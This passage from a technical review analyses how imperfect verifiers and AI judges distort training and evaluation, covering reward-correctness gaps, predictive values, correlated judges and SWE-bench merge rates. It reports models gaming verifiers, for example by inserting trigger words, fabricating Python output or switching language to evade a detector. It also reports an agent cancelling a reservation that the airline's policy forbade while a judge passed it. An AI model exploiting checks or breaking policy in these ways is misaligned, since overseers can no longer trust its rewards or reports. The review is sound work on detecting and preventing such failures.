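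| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers off by less than 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and false rejections mostly delayed learning, although OLMo still ended well behind in two cases. The models learned to avoid the formats that the verifier rejected. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words, which caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

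The false acceptances did much more harm. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so training plateaued. Training also plateaued with the "Certainly" error, since a model can begin with that word and still do the sum correctly. The "python" error led the models to write Python-like code and invent its output, and accuracy collapsed.

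Egashira and colleagues then tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers in OLMo. How often the untrained model used a phrase and the phrase's conditional advantage largely predicted the outcome. The conditional advantage is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing the phrase, so it is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
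|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases occur naturally in correct working, so they spread along with it, and training reached a plateau. "Let me verify" was less common and tended to accompany wrong answers, so it disappeared as the model improved. "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, was common enough to spread before the model improved, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

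The initial error rate was a poor guide to these outcomes. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted by limiting it to one side of the right number. The new verifier made strictly fewer mistakes on the untrained model's answers but produced a worse model, apparently because it pushed the answers consistently too high or too low. Another model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that error did not harm it.

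These experiments used simple arithmetic and planted errors, but the main pattern held over three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. Real verifiers can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that gave too much weight to the opening words of an argument. Training against it produced a model that wrote "Thought Process:" in 94 per cent of its outputs. Another judge accepted empty responses, and five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

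Not every systematic false acceptance is exploitable. Gupta and Joshi (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026) trained small code models on real test suites that accept some wrong programs. They report that the leaky tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and that the number of false acceptances did not grow. Each leak was specific to one task, so there was no general trick to learn. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find tricks they missed.

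### How strong the evidence is

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. This resolves much of the apparent conflict, because *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* studied random errors, while most of the collapses come from errors that the model could trigger. The conclusion is convincing for the tasks studied, but they cover a narrow range.

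Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Some Qwen models improve under almost any reward. In one study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of competition problems by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Possible explanations include a side effect of the training algorithm and test problems that the Qwen model had already seen. Whatever the cause, an improvement in a Qwen model doesn't show that the model learned from the verifier. Several important results each come from a single run, and the survey found no training studies of verifiers for agents.

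Random errors may also sometimes do more harm than the theory predicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped the rewards for 30 per cent of questions, although J was still 0.4. A Qwen model did well with 40 per cent flipped.

It is also unclear whether false acceptances harm training more than false rejections when J is the same. Gupta and Joshi say they do, citing *Rate or Fate?*, where a J of 0.3 gave 14.6 per cent accuracy with only false acceptances and 16.0 per cent with only false rejections. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found the opposite. J was also equal in Egashira and colleagues' experiments with random 50 per cent errors. There, false rejections lowered OLMo's score by 7 points more than false acceptances did, but lowered Qwen's by 2 points less.

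The equation in *Rate or Fate?* offers a partial explanation. Learning speed depends on J / σ, and σ depends on how often the model is right. At the 12.8 per cent accuracy where that experiment began, the equation predicts learning more than twice as fast with only false rejections as with only false acceptances. Above 50 per cent accuracy, the prediction reverses. False acceptances may therefore slow learning more than false rejections while a model is weak, but less once it is strong. The equation does not account for the small size of real groups. At 12.8 per cent accuracy, with 70 per cent of right answers rejected, about three quarters of groups of eight would contain no passes.

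When errors are random, neither false acceptances nor false rejections are always more dangerous. When the model can trigger or avoid the errors, false acceptances are clearly more dangerous. False rejections still matter, and they are common in rule-based checkers. *TinyV* (2025) uses a small model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected, which sped up training and raised pass rates by up to 10 per cent.

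### Why the first calibration expires

Error rates measured before training may not hold later, because training changes the model's answers. In the example with the opening phrase, a careful calibration would correctly report a J of 0.6 at the start, but that figure would be badly wrong by the end. A verifier can also accept more mistakes simply because they become more convincing as the model improves, as happened with the coding agents.

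High accuracy on a fixed test set is only a rough guide to how well a verifier will work as a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with at most 81 per cent accuracy made a model worse, and judges with at least 92 per cent made it better. They also describe a checker that was far more accurate than a standard one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

A team also cannot protect a training run by correcting the rewards with the original error rates. Such corrections help when errors depend only on whether the answer is right. They failed, even with the true error rates, when the errors came from wrong reference answers that matched the model's own mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested these corrections against an error that the model can exploit.

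They recommend measuring both of the verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting a trusted score alongside the training reward. The final measurement shows what went wrong, but only after the team has paid for the run.

### Auditing a training run

An audit during training can catch the problem earlier. At regular intervals, the team samples outputs from the current model and has people label them without seeing the verifier's verdicts. The team can then track the reward-correctness gap, which *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines as the average reward minus the share of outputs that are correct.

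The gap changes even if the verifier's error rates do not, so it needs some interpretation. Suppose a team trains a model with the imaginary verifier and the average reward rises from 60 to 78 per cent.

| | Before training | Later, with the same error rates | Later, according to an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Outputs that are good | 50% | 80% | 55% |
| Gap | +10 points | −2 points | +23 points |
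| Passes that are wrong | 25% | 8% | 37% |

If the error rates stay the same, the gap should shrink as the model improves, because fewer bad outputs remain for the verifier to accept. Even a constant gap is therefore a warning sign when the reward is rising. In the last column the gap has more than doubled, and if sensitivity is still 0.9, the false positive rate has risen from 0.3 to 0.63. A random sample of 100 outputs has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is small enough to detect a change this large.

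The team should also label extra outputs that the verifier passed, since exploited errors appear among them. If many wrong passes share an opening phrase, a format or an unusual length, the model has probably found a feature that triggers a pass. The team still needs to label a smaller sample of rejected outputs to detect false rejections.

Audits have to be frequent. The near-miss error took about 50 steps to reach a false positive rate of almost 1, and the collapses into empty outputs took about 170. A team that audits only the final model will usually be too late. It should decide in advance how large a gap will stop the run, and save checkpoints so that it can return to an earlier one.

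Human labels are too slow and expensive to collect at every training step, so a team can use a second verifier to check the model's outputs between audits. It should make different mistakes from the first, and the team must keep it out of the reward, or the model may learn to exploit it too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* uses a stricter version of the training verifier for this purpose, and warns that even zero false acceptances in its tests would not prove the stricter version correct. A verifier kept out of the reward can still miss problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that was trained against one set of judges and produced outputs that also fooled the separate judge meant to check them.

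Once an audit finds a problem, the team can repair the verifier, remove the affected tasks or add trusted verdicts to the training. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they did this every tenth step, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect verdict every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers.

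*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes using the audit labels in training, on the premise that verdicts alone can't reduce exploits without also losing right answers, since both receive the same reward. The method calculates an update that would make the audited exploits less likely, removes the part that would slow the growth of the overall pass rate, and adds the rest to the normal update. A team that does this needs other labels for its audits, because the ones it trains on are no longer an independent check.

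The underlying problem predates training on pass/fail verdicts. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in learned reward models and called it overoptimisation. With enough training against an imperfect reward model, the reward keeps rising while true quality begins to fall. The 4-billion-parameter judge's rewards likewise rose while the model's code got worse. The decline showed up only in the unit tests, which the researchers had kept out of the reward.

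## How likely an output is to be right once it has passed

Sensitivity is the chance that a good output passes. Someone who has received a passed output needs to know the chance that it is good, which is called the predictive value of a pass. This value depends on the share of good outputs among all those checked. In the running example, 450 of the imaginary verifier's 600 passes are good, so the predictive value is 0.75.

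### From error rates to a probability

An output can pass because it is good and the verifier accepts it, or because it is bad and the verifier accepts it by mistake. Bayes' rule gives the share of passes that are good:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

The table applies this to the imaginary verifier, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3. The last column shows the share of rejected outputs that are good.

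| Base rate | Passes that are good | Rejections that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 56% |

On easy tasks, nearly all outputs that pass are right, but so are most of the outputs that are rejected. On hard tasks, three in four outputs that pass are wrong, as are nearly all of those rejected.

The rule is simpler when stated in odds, as in *Odds Law* (2026). A pass multiplies the odds that an output is good by sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 3 for the imaginary verifier. Odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9. One check can't raise the odds by more than this factor, however the output was produced. Raising a base rate of 0.1 to a predictive value of 0.95 means multiplying the odds by 171, so a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 would need a false positive rate of about 0.5 per cent.

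This factor can differ greatly between verifiers with similar Youden indices. The reward model in the first section's table has almost the same J as the imaginary verifier, but a pass from it multiplies the odds that an output is good by 30, so at a base rate of 0.5 about 97 per cent of the outputs it passes are good.

Published error rates can be misread because researchers define "false-acceptance rate" differently. Fang and colleagues use it for the share of accepted outputs that people reject, which is one minus the predictive value. Others use it for the false positive rate. At a base rate of 0.1, the imaginary verifier's false-acceptance rate would be 75 per cent under the first definition and 30 per cent under the second.

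An average base rate can also mislead. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90 per cent good outputs, and half are hard, with 10 per cent. The average base rate is 50 per cent, and 75 per cent of all outputs that pass are good. But an output that passes is 96 per cent likely to be good if the task is easy and only 25 per cent likely if it is hard.

### Trying again until something passes

Many systems generate an answer, check it and try again if it fails. Suppose a model gets one hard task right a tenth of the time and its attempts are independent. With the imaginary verifier, each attempt has a 9 per cent chance of being right and passing, and a 27 per cent chance of being wrong and passing. The first answer to pass is therefore right 9 times in 36, or 25 per cent of the time, however many attempts it took. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves this in general and shows that the average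 number of attempts is one divided by the pass rate, which here is 2.8.

More attempts do make it likelier that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance that N attempts at one task end in a right answer:

success = predictive value × [1 − (1 − pass rate)ᴺ]

For the hard task, the chance of ending with a right answer is 9 per cent with one attempt, 18 per cent with three and just under 25 per cent with ten. The chance of ending with a wrong answer rises from 27 per cent with one attempt to 74 per cent with ten. Ten attempts include at least one right answer 65 per cent of the time, but the verifier usually accepts a wrong one first.

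Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew attention to this ceiling when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by retrying. They had models write short Python programs, used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and treated a much larger set of tests as the truth. If a strong model's first attempts are right more often than a weak model's passing attempts, no amount of retrying lets the weak model catch up. When they set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the gain from a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. For the hard task above, the best number of attempts is zero whenever the penalty is more than a third of the gain.

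In their data, the share of accepted programs that were wrong also grew with the number of attempts. This is consistent with the constant 25 per cent, which applies to a single task. In a mixture of tasks, the easy ones pass early, so later attempts are mostly at hard ones. The table shows this for 100 easy and 100 hard tasks like those described earlier.

| Attempt | Tasks still without a pass | Base rate on those tasks | New passes that are right |
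|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 50% | 75% |
| Second | 80 | 26% | 51% |
| Third | 44 | 15% | 34% |

The same pattern appeared in mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before one passed, and had experts check a sample of the passes. The experts rejected 28 per cent where two attempts were enough, 35 per cent where it took three or four, and 49 per cent where it took five to eight. Two AI judges rejected far fewer, at most 24 per cent in the hardest group, so a team relying on them would have missed at least half of the passes that experts rejected in that group. A system should therefore report how many attempts it made along with its final answer.

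Strong and weak models differ in a way that is easy to misread. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weak models' passes were wrong. Iyengar found that strong models' wrong programs were more likely to pass: across 17 models, the false positive rate ran from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. Both can be true, because a strong model produces few wrong programs. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, a false positive rate of 31 per cent makes about 3 per cent of its passes wrong. A weak model that is right 10 per cent of the time, with a false positive rate of 1.5 per cent, has 12 per cent wrong passes. (This assumes that every right program passes.)

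Scores can partly overcome the ceiling. A system can generate a fixed number of answers and submit the one with the highest score, so success depends on how accurate the top scores are. Iyengar tested this with a combined score from many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, this method chose a right answer 86 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for accepting whatever a judge passed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it did worse than a single judge. A small trial on labelled examples can show which method suits a task.

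Errors also accumulate when every step of an agent's long task must be right. At a base rate of 0.9, each accepted step is 96 per cent likely to be right, but the chance that ten such steps are all correct is only about 70 per cent. At a base rate of 0.5, that chance is 6 per cent.

### Checking only part of an output

A report or summary may contain dozens of factual claims, and a reviewer may have time to check only a few. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate what a pass then says about the whole text. In their model a text has n claims and is either entirely correct, with probability p, or contains f false claims. The reviewer checks b claims at random, never makes a mistake, and passes the text if all b are true. A flawed text passes when the sample happens to miss every false claim:

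q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

predictive value = p / [p + (1 − p) × q]

C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If two of ten claims are false and the reviewer checks five, q is 56 / 252, or 0.22. If half of all texts are flawed, the predictive value is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22), or 0.82. The table extends the calculation to longer texts, still with two false claims. The last two columns show how many claims the reviewer has to check to reach a given predictive value.

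| Claims in text | Flawed texts that pass five checks | Predictive value | Checks for 0.8 | Checks for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

For a text of 80 claims, five successful checks raise the chance that it is sound from 50 to only 53 per cent. To keep the same assurance as texts get longer, the reviewer has to check roughly the same fraction of the claims. If the reviewer still makes only five checks, the pass rate rises from 61 per cent of texts at 10 claims to 94 per cent at 80. A system rewarded for passing could therefore pass more often by padding its text with true but unimportant claims.

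The dilution is much weaker if the number of errors grows in proportion to the length of the text. When a fifth of the claims in a flawed text are false, the predictive value falls only from 0.82 at 10 claims to 0.76 at 80. Spot checks are least informative about texts in which only a small share of the claims are false.

Bańka and Chudziak also tested the model on texts assembled from fact-checking benchmarks, and the results matched the formula closely. But they used the benchmarks' own labels as the checker and chose the number of false claims themselves, so the match confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence about real AI-written texts. If the imaginary verifier, which is imperfect, checked the five claims and its errors were independent, the predictive values would fall to 0.70 at 10 claims and 0.52 at 80, and 41 per cent of entirely correct texts would fail. A reviewer who can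 tell which claims are risky or important should check those first, but the formula does not apply to a sample chosen this way.

The predictive value needed depends on the benefit of accepting a sound text and the harm of accepting a flawed one. If the benefit is V and the harm is L, accepting is worthwhile when the predictive value is at least L / (V + L). When L is four times V, this threshold is 0.8. Five checks are enough to reach it for the 10-claim text but not for any of the longer ones.

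### Asking more than one verifier

Another way to strengthen a pass is to have a second verifier check the same output. Unlike retrying, this adds evidence about the same answer. If the second verifier has the imaginary verifier's error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, each pass multiplies the odds by 3. Two passes then turn odds of 1 to 1 into 9 to 1, and the predictive value rises from 0.75 after one pass to 0.90 after two. However, only 81 per cent of good outputs pass both checks. If the second verifier always gives the same verdict as the first, the predictive value stays at 0.75.

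Real AI judges fall between these extremes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge how the two sentences in a pair relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The reference label for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. If the two verifiers above had that correlation on both good and bad outputs, two passes would raise the predictive value to 0.83, about half the improvement that independent errors would bring.

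Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

For nine judges this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges would give only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent errors would have made this about 0.02 per cent. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of items and its best member on 71.8, and on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel. (The formula comes from survey sampling, where it describes the precision of an average, so it shouldn't be used as the number of times to multiply the odds by 3.)

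Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions in online shops, found a clearer difference, with a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Even a different kind of model may share the errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three ordinary AI judges repeated 82 of 84 confident mistakes by JEV, a commercial judge that returns probabilities without writing any text.

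Some of these shared errors are probably errors in the labels. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had a person re-examine 26 benchmark answers that JEV and GPT-6 Astra had both apparently misjudged. The person saw neither the labels nor the verdicts, and in 24 cases the evidence did not support the benchmark's label. The 100 people were also divided on many of Kohli's items. Measured correlations may therefore be too high, but even on the items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

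Taking a majority of several verdicts can make a pass less reliable. Iyengar compared one verdict, from a judge picked at random out of eight, with the majority of nine such verdicts. On MATH-500, the single verdict accepted 93.1 per cent of right answers and 50.7 per cent of wrong ones, while the majority accepted 95.5 and 53.4 per cent. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting makes an error more likely when most judges make it. On GPQA, where fewer wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. Voting lowers the predictive value of a pass whenever it increases acceptances of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptances of right ones.

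A team can estimate how often outputs that pass two verifiers are good by labelling a random sample of them and counting the good ones. This does not require estimating any correlation between the verifiers. A second verifier that uses different evidence, such as running the code instead of reading it, seems more likely to help than another model reading the same text.

### Judges that state their confidence

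The predictive value treats all passes alike, but some are safer than others. If a judge reports a probability that its verdict is right, a team can accept the confident passes and send the rest to a person. Suppose the imaginary verifier attached one of three levels of confidence to each of its 600 passes:

| Stated confidence | Passes | Good outputs | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 270 | 0.90 |
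| 0.85 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |

A reliability curve plots the last column against the first. Perfect probability calibration would put every point on the diagonal. These points all lie below it, so the judge is overconfident. The expected calibration error averages the gaps of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, weighted by the number of passes, which gives 0.125. The result depends on how the analyst groups the confidences, and it is very noisy on small samples.

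The confidences are still useful because they rank the passes correctly. If the team accepts only passes with a confidence of 0.95, the predictive value rises from 0.75 to 0.90, and people have to check the other 300. Recalibration would replace 0.95 with 0.90, 0.85 with 0.70 and 0.70 with 0.40. The confidences would then match how often the outputs are right, but the ranking would stay the same, so the judge would be no better at telling good outputs from bad.

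Li and colleagues tested this kind of abstention on 4,850 judgements about which of two answers was better or whether an answer was factual. JEV was right 55 per cent of the time when its confidence was below 0.6 and 98 per cent of the time when it was 1. When its confidence was at least 0.9, it did as well as GPT-6 Astra, a far more expensive judge. Below that, GPT-6 Astra was 7 points more accurate. On 1,610 new pairs of answers, they accepted JEV's confident verdicts and passed the remaining 31 per cent to GPT-6 Astra. This was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 Astra for everything and cost 41 per cent as much.

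The method fails when a judge is confidently wrong. On 200 general responses with no reference text to check against, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels only 54 to 56 per cent of the time, while their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's confidence did not separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones at all, so no threshold would have helped on these responses.

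A team should also not set a threshold by assuming that a model's stated confidence is accurate. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested this approach with GPT-4 and a target of 85 per cent agreement with people. On two of the four datasets, the accepted verdicts missed the target in every run. The team can instead choose the threshold from labelled examples. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) looks for a threshold that keeps the error rate among the accepted verdicts below a chosen limit with, for example, 95 per cent confidence. By the 3/n rule, a limit of 5 per cent requires about 60 labelled cases above the threshold, even if none is an error.

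With about 100 labels, Li and colleagues found that picking the threshold that looked best carried about a 45 per cent risk of losing more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 Astra. Allowing for uncertainty by using a cautious lower bound on accuracy cut the risk to about 5 per cent. Such guarantees assume that higher confidence means lower risk, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that this assumption breaks down as a judge has to choose among more candidates.

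### When the base rate changes

Confidence that is accurate on one set of outputs can be badly wrong on another, even if the judge reads both equally well. If only the base rate has changed, the correction is:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose a confidence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, is accurate when half the outputs are good. On tasks with a base rate of 0.1, the correction divides those odds by 9, giving 1 to 1, so the same confidence means a 50 per cent chance that the output is good. Retrying can also lower the base rate, even when the task set stays the same. In the earlier table, the base rate had dropped to 15 per cent by the third attempt, where a confidence of 0.9 would mean only about a 60 per cent chance.

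When the task changes, the base rate is rarely the only thing that changes with it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted corrections for AI judges on one kind of task, such as mathematics or summarising, and applied them to another. Adjusting for the base rate worked when they artificially changed only the base rate. When the task really changed, an automatic base-rate adjustment gave worse probabilities than no correction in 49 per cent of cases, and a correction fitted to labels from the old task did so in 34 per cent.

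Temperature scaling fitted to sixteen labels from the new task did much better than a correction carried over from another task, making the probabilities worse in only 9 per cent of cases. This method divides the logarithm of every confidence's odds by one fitted number. Dividing by 2, for example, turns 0.95 into 0.81. Most of the judges were small models, and each task had just 40 items, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one leading commercial model in the study, showed the same pattern. Its probabilities tended to get worse with a correction carried over from another task and improved with one fitted to sixteen new labels.

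A team that recalibrates a judge also has to choose the acceptance threshold again. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, recalibration pushed many confidence scores below a fixed threshold of 0.5. The share of answers accepted fell from 74 to 37 per cent, and the combined penalty for errors and abstentions rose by more than 40 per cent.

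## The gap between what is checked and what is wanted

In every calculation so far, "good" has meant whatever the reference labels record. If those labels record only whether an output meets the verifier's criterion, an output can correctly pass and still lack the property people wanted.

Suppose the imaginary verifier checks whether programs work, but the team wants programs it can add to its product. Of the 1,000 programs, 500 work, and only 300 of those are also clear and safe enough to use. The verifier passes 450 of the 500 working programs. If it passes the same share of usable programs as of other working programs, 270 of its 600 passes are usable, or 45 per cent. A perfect verifier would pass exactly the 500 working programs, and 60 per cent of its passes would be usable. Reducing the verifier's errors can't raise the share above 60 per cent, so the team would also have to check whether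 programs are clear and safe enough.

Measuring this gap requires labels for the wanted property itself. People have now collected such labels for software tests, customer-service agents and formal proofs.

### Patches that pass the tests but would not be merged

SWE-bench Verified grades a patch, or proposed code change, only by running tests. A project's maintainers want more than passing tests before they merge a patch into the main code. In a March 2026 study, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written patches.

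The patches came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as in ordinary code review, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34 per cent merge rate scores 50.

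After this adjustment, merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The published counts imply that about 56 per cent of the patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 21 per cent, or just over 30 per cent after the adjustment. (Dividing by 0.68 is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a specificity of 1, so it assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should reject. If they sometimes do, the true gap is wider.)

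The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests don't check style, so a patch with bad style can still pass. But a patch that passes without solving the problem reveals a defect in the tests, usually that they cover too few of the situations the code has to handle.

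The faults maintainers found in passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not work properly. More of Claude Opus 4's patches had poor code quality as their only fault, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

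METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85 per cent of the human patches met. The models still scored roughly half as high by this standard as they did on the tests, so fussiness about finishing touches does not explain the gap.

METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers revise their patches after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The study covers only part of one benchmark and uses one program to run the agents. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches.

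METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This seems reasonable, because a review of 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. METR's finding that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores is much less certain. The difference was 9.6 points a year, but among models that were the best available at their release, it was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

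### Newer models and other standards

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well behind the best, but a study of security repairs gives some evidence on a later model. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that researchers at Northwestern University gave coding agents 112 real security bugs to fix. Many benchmarks for such repairs check only whether the input that used to crash the program still does. The newest of three generations of Claude models stopped the crash about 90 per cent of the time, but passed the maintainers' tests for the real fix only about 61 per cent of the time.

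A patch for one bug in the programming language PHP can stop the crash by reporting an error whenever the inputs look unusual, but it also blocks calls that PHP is supposed to handle. This patch passes all of PHP's older tests and fails only the test written for the real fix.

This study compares a narrow verifier with a broader one, so it can't show how often maintainers would merge a current model's work. The broader verifier makes mistakes too. It failed one correct repair because the agent had added its own test, which clashed with the maintainers' test file.

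Merging is an imperfect sign of good code. According to *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), developers merged 73.5 per cent of the AI-written proposals to reorganise existing code. Some of the merged proposals introduced new security warnings that the developers did not visibly discuss. A warning is not always a real flaw, but a team can't treat a merge as proof that code is secure.

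### Tests that demand too much or too little

Benchmark tests can also differ from the task they are supposed to grade. OpenAI had encouraged developers to move from SWE-bench Verified to the harder SWE-Bench Pro, on which the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew that advice in July 2026 after an audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

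An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher decided whether it was broken. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 per cent.

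Some of the tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned. Some tasks left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. These faults can cause correct solutions to fail. Other tests barely checked the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass.

Lax tests are probably the hardest of these faults to find, because a wrong pass looks like a success, while a wrong rejection leaves a failed attempt for someone to investigate. The engineers chose lax tests as the most common problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1 per cent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so neither could find faults in them.

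The models' high scores are consistent with the audit. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80 per cent of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Passing a task with lax tests proves little, and a model that meets an unstated requirement may have guessed it or remembered the original solution.

### A judge that passes forbidden actions

An agent that handles customer requests has to follow the company's rules and leave its records in the right state. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examines how well different verifiers check both, using 2,160 simulated conversations, or episodes, from the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench. The benchmark scores each episode by comparing the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key. Companies with real customers have no answer key, so they often use an AI judge that reads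 the conversation.

In one episode, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, which the airline's policy does not allow. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The benchmark fails the episode because the database should not have changed, but the judge passes it.

The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2 per cent of the episodes but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2 per cent. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

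To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing the answer key or any verifier's verdict. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the records or leave them alone. The table shows the percentage of episodes on which each verifier agreed with the final labels, weighted to represent all the episodes. The "write check" is a simple rule that compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred.

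| Verifier | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | 81.8 | 65.3 | 75.8 |
| AI judge | 58.4 | 67.2 | 57.5 |
| AI judge with the policy document | 62.2 | 67.1 | 60.0 |
| Write check | 76.6 | 59.5 | 70.8 |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8 | 68.8 | 55.6 |

The judge did hardly better than answering "yes" every time. None of the verifiers beat that baseline on whether the agent had followed the policy, so a pass from any of them was almost no evidence of compliance. People also found this question hard. The two annotators' kappa was only 0.31, even after they met to agree on the standard.

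According to the final labels, the agent made a forbidden change to the database in 11 episodes. The judge passed all 11 when given a shortened transcript and 10 when given the full one. Without the policy, it could not identify some of these changes as forbidden. But giving it the policy didn't help, so it was also misapplying the rules it had.

Im then tried stronger judges on the full transcripts. The last two columns cover the 55 episodes that the annotators considered correct in all three respects.

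| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11), without policy | With policy | Correct episodes failed (of 55), without policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
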